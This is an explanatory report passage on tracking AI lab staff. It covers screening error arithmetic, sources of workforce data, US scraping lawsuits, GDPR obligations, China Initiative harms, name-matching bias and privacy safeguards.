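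OpenAlex says its matching has more than 98 percent precision and 90 percent recall for most academic institutions, but warns that this still leaves millions of errors across more than 500 million works. It advises screeners to read the affiliation printed on the paper and never to treat a match as proof. Screeners should also look for links the database missed, since it can't match an organisation that has no registry entry. Researchers can check their profiles and ask for corrections, but many screening tools use private databases that the researchers can't see.

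Even a small error rate produces mostly false flags when real links are rare. Suppose an agency screens 20,000 people, of whom 20 have a real link to a listed organisation. The software detects 90 percent of real links and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else:

- Correct flags = 20 × 0.9 = 18
- False flags = 19,980 × 0.005 = about 100
- Share of flags that are correct = 18 / 118 = about 15 percent

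About 85 percent of the flags are wrong, and two people with real links get through. The next table changes only the false-link rate.

| False-link rate | False flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 18 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 18 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 18 | 90% |

For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the software could make only one false link per 10,000 people. Checking the flags is much easier. At 20 minutes each, 118 flags would take about 39 hours. If the checkers dismissed 95 percent of the false flags and kept 95 percent of the correct ones, about 22 would remain, and only 17 of those (77 percent) would be correct. The agency should therefore also ask the researcher before deciding anything.

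An average rate also doesn't show who gets the false flags. If 2,000 of the 20,000 people have common names, and their false-link rate is 3 percent, this tenth of the group would receive 60 of the 100 false flags.

### Better information from labs and their staff

Governments could get some of this information without matching public records if labs published their staff numbers every quarter, with arrivals and departures listed separately for research, safety and other work. Anthropic's share filing shows that a company can publish a total when the law requires one. The quarterly numbers would show what share of safety staff left, but not where people came from or went. Each lab might also define "safety" in the way that made it look best, so the numbers would be hard to compare without common definitions.

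A regulator could instead collect confidential rosters. If every lab sent it a list of staff with tax numbers and job dates, the regulator could identify who had moved between labs, with almost no false matches. It could then publish only totals. Scher proposes a similar system, in which high-risk organisations would keep records and give inspectors selected ones on request. His examples are meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, but a staff list would fit the same system. Such a list would be valuable to spies and recruiters, so the regulator would have to protect it well.

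A statistics office could count moves from tax records without asking the labs for anything. Because the records arrive with a delay and rules limit what can be published about small groups, the office might be able to produce an annual table of moves between AI companies and universities, but probably not a table of moves from one lab's safety team.

Whistleblowers can report what people are actually working on, which none of the other sources shows.

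| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers published by labs | Staff totals, arrivals and departures | Where people came from and went |
| Confidential rosters | Moves between the labs that report | Labs outside the regulator's reach |
| Tax statistics | Moves and pay across a whole country | Most contractors, small groups and recent months |
| Whistleblowers | The work itself | Anything nobody reports |

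Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of a report depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 300 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 95 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. If those 20 are loyal enough that each has only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, it falls to 2 percent.

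Rewards and legal protection could improve those odds. Scher takes the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cancel contract terms that forbid such reports and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The law would also have to define clearly which disclosures it protects. Curi reported that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and staff elsewhere may hesitate to report if they can't tell what they may disclose.

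### Whether public tracking is enough

Anyone can start public tracking now, because it needs no new law and no help from the labs, and outsiders can repeat the work to check the results. It also covers companies that a regulator can't reach. No American agency could easily make DeepSeek hand over a staff list, but anyone can read the names on its papers. When the group being tracked is small, checking each person by hand can make up for weak matching. Checking 300 safety researchers at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, which a newspaper or a think tank could manage.

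Waiting longer won't reveal people who have no public record. Labs also control much of the evidence, since they decide what to publish and whom to credit, so a lab could do a lot to hide a staff change from a public tracker. A legal duty to report would make hiding it riskier, because a false report could bring a penalty.

Public tracking is probably enough to estimate national totals and, if coverage is even, concentration. Collecting every researcher's tax number just to improve those figures would be hard to justify. Departures of safety staff are a better reason to require disclosure, and publishing totals would provide much of the needed information without naming anyone. An international agreement would need interviews, inspectors and protected whistleblowers, because a government that broke it would be trying to deceive the other parties.

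All staff records will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who could report a violation, although managers and data-centre workers may remain. Scher argues that once AI is good enough at research, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts. Even a perfect roster would not reveal such a project, because the project would have hired nobody.

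## Law, privacy and harm to the people tracked

Copying thousands of public job profiles can break a contract or a privacy law, and the resulting dataset can harm the people in it. American lawsuits have mostly been about how a company collected the profiles, while European law also covers what the company does with them afterwards.

### hiQ and the public profile

hiQ Labs used bots to copy names, job titles and work histories from public LinkedIn profiles, a practice called scraping. One of its products, Keeper, told employers which of their staff were most likely to leave for another company. In May 2017 LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access.

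LinkedIn relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, which bans access to a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, Judge Berzon (2022) wrote for the Ninth Circuit appeals court that this ban probably didn't cover public profiles. The court reasoned that people need authorization only when a site limits who can get in, for example by requiring a password, so nobody needs it to read a public page.

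The hiQ ruling was preliminary. The company only had to raise serious questions to keep its access while the case continued, and the court left open claims for breach of contract, trespass, copyright infringement and breach of privacy.

On the contract claim, the trial court concluded in October 2022 that LinkedIn's User Agreement enforceably bans unauthorised scraping and fake accounts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022). hiQ's law firm, Farella Braun + Martel, writes in *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say About the Legality of Data Scraping* that LinkedIn won outright in that decision on only one activity, hiring contractors to create fake accounts. LinkedIn's law firm, Orrick (2022), notes that the court hadn't decided whether LinkedIn had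 given up its right to enforce the agreement. That question arose because LinkedIn executives had attended conferences where hiQ openly discussed its scraping.

The companies settled that December. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated copying from LinkedIn, whether logged in or not, and had to delete its LinkedIn data and the software that used it. It also accepted that it could be liable under the hacking law, partly because it had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. Proskauer notes in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) that the two sides agreed to these points, so they don't set a precedent for other cases.

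The version of LinkedIn's agreement that hiQ signed banned copying other people's profiles by "manual work" as well as by scraping, so a researcher who logs in and types job histories into a spreadsheet may also be in breach. It's less clear whether the agreement binds someone without an account. Berzon noted that LinkedIn hadn't explained how it could enforce the agreement against hiQ after ending hiQ's membership.

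### Proxycurl and other data sellers

In January 2025 LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, which sold profile data to other companies. LinkedIn accused it of creating hundreds of thousands of fake accounts and scraping millions of profiles (Pollock, 2025, *LinkedIn files lawsuit against data scraping company*). Proxycurl closed that July. Its founder wrote in *Proxycurl Shuts Down. Thank you* (Nubela, 2025) that the business had reached about $10 million in revenue but couldn't afford to fight LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, and that even a win would not have recovered its legal fees.

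The outcome is therefore weak evidence of who was right, but it matters to anyone who buys such data. According to Social Media Today, the settlement required Proxycurl to delete everything it had obtained without permission and to send the court's order to its customers. A tracker that depends on one seller could lose its source within months.

LinkedIn sued another seller, ProAPIs, in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data* (2025) reports that this complaint covered data that LinkedIn keeps behind a password, to which hiQ's argument about public pages doesn't apply. In February 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Strikes Deal to Settle Scraping Battle With Startup* (2026).

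### American rulings in 2026

Since the hiQ case, website operators have looked for other laws to use against scrapers. *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention*, a commentary by McCarthy that favours scrapers, describes a shift to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. The law appeals to operators partly because fair use, the usual defence for copying, may not apply.

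Two courts reached different results in 2026 on the same anti-bot system, Google's SearchGuard. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that on 20 July a California judge dismissed Google's case against SerpApi, which sells copies of Google's search results. The DMCA does not protect results that contain no copyrighted material. Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google’s DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* adds that Google could try again over licensed images if it could show that their owners had authorised SearchGuard.

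Reddit did better against the same company. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that let most of Reddit's DMCA claims go ahead. The judge accepted that SearchGuard could count as an access control even though people can read the same pages freely. He or she compared it to a door that opens only for residents. Reddit had also described its agreements with Google in more detail than Google had described its own licences.

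Job histories seem harder to protect through copyright law than Reddit posts. Copyright doesn't cover facts, and the judge in Reddit's case distinguished sentences from names and titles, which are too short to qualify. But many profiles contain paragraphs that their owners wrote, so copying whole pages is riskier than copying only employers and dates.

Copyright law can also help scrapers. In May 2024 a California court ruled against X, formerly Twitter, in its case against the data company Bright Data. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use barring data scraping* explains that the court thought copyright law, rather than a website's contract, should govern how far people may copy users' public posts. This ruling is hard to reconcile with the contract ruling against hiQ, and a tracker can't safely assume that other courts will agree with it.

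In the third 2026 ruling, on 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI shopping agent off Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, because the agent worked through the customer's computer. An agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently, and contract claims remain possible. If the same reasoning applies to a tracker, the person who sends an agent to collect profiles, rather than the agent's developer, could be legally responsible for the access.

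The table gives a rough idea of the legal risk in the United States.

| How the tracker gets its data | Main legal risk |
|---|---|
| Copying names from published papers | Very little |
| Copying public profiles without an account | Unsettled contract, trespass and DMCA claims |
| Copying profiles while logged in | Breach of the website's terms |
| Using fake accounts | Breach of terms, and possibly the hacking law |
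| Buying from a data firm | The firm's own legal trouble |

### Published facts under European and British law

In the hiQ case, the Ninth Circuit doubted that people who make a profile public expect it to stay private. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a job title they posted publicly. Britain has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. Both sets of rules can apply to a tracker based elsewhere if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU or Britain, and following their careers may well count as monitoring.

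Anyone tracking lab staff first needs a lawful basis for using their personal data. Few could get consent from thousands of people, so most would rely on "legitimate interests". This requires a genuine purpose, data necessary for that purpose, and a judgment that the interests of the people tracked don't outweigh it. A yearly count of moves between labs meets these requirements more easily than a searchable list of named staff.

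People's privacy settings affect that judgment. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined Kaspr €240,000. The company had collected contact details from LinkedIn, including those of people who had restricted who could see them. It also kept data for five years after each update, so someone who changed jobs often could stay in the database indefinitely. A lab tracker that restarts its retention period at every move would have the same problem with the people its operators most want to follow.

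The tracker must also tell people that it holds their data, normally within a month. An exception applies where this would take disproportionate effort, particularly for research, but it has limits. In 2019 Poland's regulator fined Bisnode, which had taken details of millions of business owners from public registers and emailed only the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had. More than 12,000 of those it emailed objected. A lab tracker can often find a work address, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't reach anyone.

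The tracker also has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to correct or erase wrong data, so it can't leave a known false match in place just because the total is still about right. People can ask for corrections or object to being in the file at all. If someone objects, a tracker relying on legitimate interests has to stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Data protection law lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it longer, and sometimes refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously damage the study. In return, they have to limit what they collect and protect it. British law generally withholds these exemptions when the work is used to make decisions about particular people, so a university that built a roster for a study couldn't rely on them if it used the roster to screen job applicants.

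Most of the data protection provisions in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act took effect in February 2026, including a definition of scientific research that covers commercial work. Since June, organisations have also needed a process for handling data protection complaints. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including a definition of scientific research.

### What the China Initiative did to researchers

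The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. In one serious case, a court sentenced Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine technology.

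The programme also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions. The government argued that funders can't judge a conflict of interest they don't know about. One case ended in the conviction of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied about payments from a Chinese university.

Other prosecutions failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after prosecutors accused him of hiding a link to a Beijing university. A judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, about a year after his arrest, when officials at the agency that had funded him said he hadn't been required to disclose the links in question.

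MIT Technology Review built a database of 77 cases from the Justice Department's China Initiative and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Critics saw this as evidence of racial profiling. The figure alone doesn't prove profiling, since a programme about China would be expected to involve many people with ties there, but it does show that any mistakes would have mostly harmed people of Chinese heritage. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one name had fed a harmful perception of bias.

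Many people who weren't charged were affected too. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. About 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

These prosecutions generally didn't depend on false matches. Hu and Chen did have contacts in China, but investigators drew unsupported conclusions from them. A tracker can therefore cause harm even when every link is correct, because an entry like "Beijing, 2016–2019" doesn't show whether someone was a student, a visiting lecturer or a spy. If the match is false, the accused person also has to explain a job that someone else held.

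### Who bears the errors

Matching errors are more likely for people with common Chinese names, because many different names are spelled the same in pinyin, as Zhao and Chen noted. Korean researchers face a similar problem, because about 45 percent of South Koreans have the surname Kim, Lee or Park. Many people from southern India use an initial or a father's name instead of a family name, and databases often put it in the wrong field.

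A tracker could use a stricter matching threshold for common names, but this would also be unfair because it would miss more of the people who have them. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 staff have common Chinese names. If the strict threshold finds 70 percent of them and the ordinary one finds 95 percent of everyone else, the roster lists 210 of them and 665 others. People with common Chinese names then make up 30 percent of the staff but 24 percent of the roster, and some of their work is missing from the record.

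Dividing each group's count by its recall gives the correct total (210 / 0.7 = 300 and 665 / 0.95 = 700). This corrects the statistics but doesn't help an individual whom the tracker has missed or confused with someone else. The correction also requires sorting people by the apparent origin of their names. European law gives data about ethnic origin extra protection, so the tracker would need a further legal ground to measure whether it was treating groups equally. Sorting by how common a name is, whatever its origin, avoids some of this difficulty and may predict errors better.

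### Spies, employers and harassment

A list of people at a frontier lab, with their specialities and past jobs, would save a foreign intelligence service much work. Such services already use LinkedIn to find people to approach. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In the Xu case, an engineer at GE Aviation was first contacted through LinkedIn. A tracker adds to the risk mainly by combining scattered details, for example by showing who has just left a lab and has no new job.

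Employers could misuse the same information. LinkedIn argued in the hiQ case that an employer who learned someone might leave could restrict the person's access to sensitive information or fire them, instead of offering a bonus to stay. At an AI lab, losing access could end a researcher's project. Judge Berzon gave LinkedIn's argument limited weight, partly because LinkedIn sold recruiters a service that alerted them when people changed their profiles.

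Lab staff also face hostility from the public. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a reported threat. There is no sign that a roster was involved, but a published list with names and office locations would make such threats easier to carry out. False matches would also put unrelated people on the list.

### When people change what they publish

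People adjust their profiles when they know who may be reading. By the time of the hiQ case, more than 50 million LinkedIn members had used a setting that stops the site from announcing profile changes to their contacts. About 20 percent of active users who edited their profiles in the year to July 2017 used it. LinkedIn took this as a sign that people were hiding job searches from their employers, but the court thought many might just want to spare their contacts the notifications. The setting did not stop a tracker from seeing the edits on public profiles.

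In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, discouraged staff from naming it on LinkedIn. If its recruits still list their old jobs, a tracker misses both their departures and their new employer.

The clearest case of a public source disappearing under scrutiny comes from China. In 2018, as American investigators took more interest in China's Thousand Talents recruitment programme, Nature reported that the names of the programme's recruits were disappearing from Chinese websites. A notice had also told institutions not to mention the programme in interview invitations. Neither investigators nor people doing ordinary research on migration could use the lists any longer.

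The reason AI labs publish fewer author lists is less clear. Competition is enough to explain it, and no lab is known to have dropped names because of trackers. There are also reasons other than tracking to limit researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Such limits would reduce moves abroad, and a tracker might wrongly take the drop as a sign that researchers had become happier at home.

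Websites also try to stop scraping, sometimes in ways that raise privacy concerns for their users. LinkedIn scans visitors' browser extensions for scraping tools, which led to two privacy lawsuits. A judge dismissed both in September 2026 but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to MLex's *LinkedIn wins dismissal of US privacy allegations over anti-scraping measures* (2026).

### Safeguards and what they cost

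Publishing totals instead of names prevents most direct harm to individuals, but outsiders then can't check the work person by person, as they could with DeepSeek's authors. As a compromise, an independent reviewer could examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate.

Small totals can still identify people. If a table shows that one safety researcher left a lab in March, colleagues will know who it was. Many statistical offices hide small numbers, and a tracker could hide any below 10. It would also have to hide a second number in the same row, because a reader who sees 14 moves to one lab, 11 to another and a total of 27 can work out that the missing figure is 2.

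This rule would remove most of the detail about frontier labs. In Keenable's list of 38 moves, 14 went from OpenAI to Meta, so at most two other routes could have reached 10. Combining several years or labs would allow some figures to be published, but it would also hide recent changes. Moves that people announced themselves leave little privacy to protect, so a separate list could include them in full.

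A correction process lets people see and fix their entries, which also improves the tracker's data. The tracker's operators have to confirm that each request comes from the person listed, preferably without collecting more documents than necessary. Removing people who object can distort the results. For example, if 100 of 1,000 staff move, and 30 percent of movers but only 10 percent of the others opt out, the measured move rate falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent. The operators can at least publish how many people opted out.

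Requiring human review before any action adds almost no work if the tracker publishes only totals, because there are no actions to review. If someone uses a match to question a visa, a grant or a job, the same checks apply as for screening software, so the decision can't be instant.

Reporting error rates for each name group takes more work than reporting one overall rate, and the results may be embarrassing. If two people each spend 20 minutes on every link, checking 300 links in each of four groups would take 800 hours, compared with 200 for a single sample of 300. A smaller tracker could compare only common and rare names.

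Deleting records on a set date limits how long a mistake or a leak can do harm. It also respects the wishes of people who have removed something from the web. Loeb & Loeb note that the judge in the Reddit case paid particular attention to scraping that defeated users' deletions, and keeping a copy of a job profile after its owner has deleted it has the same effect. But the people running a tracker need old copies to check its past figures, and they can't tell that someone has returned to a lab after five years if they deleted the record of the first job after two.

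The tracker can keep part of that ability by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. While the key exists, the GDPR still treats the tracker's file as personal data. Once the tracker destroys the key, nobody can easily add new jobs to the old careers. Even then, a distinctive career may still identify the person, so it is best to keep only totals from the oldest records.
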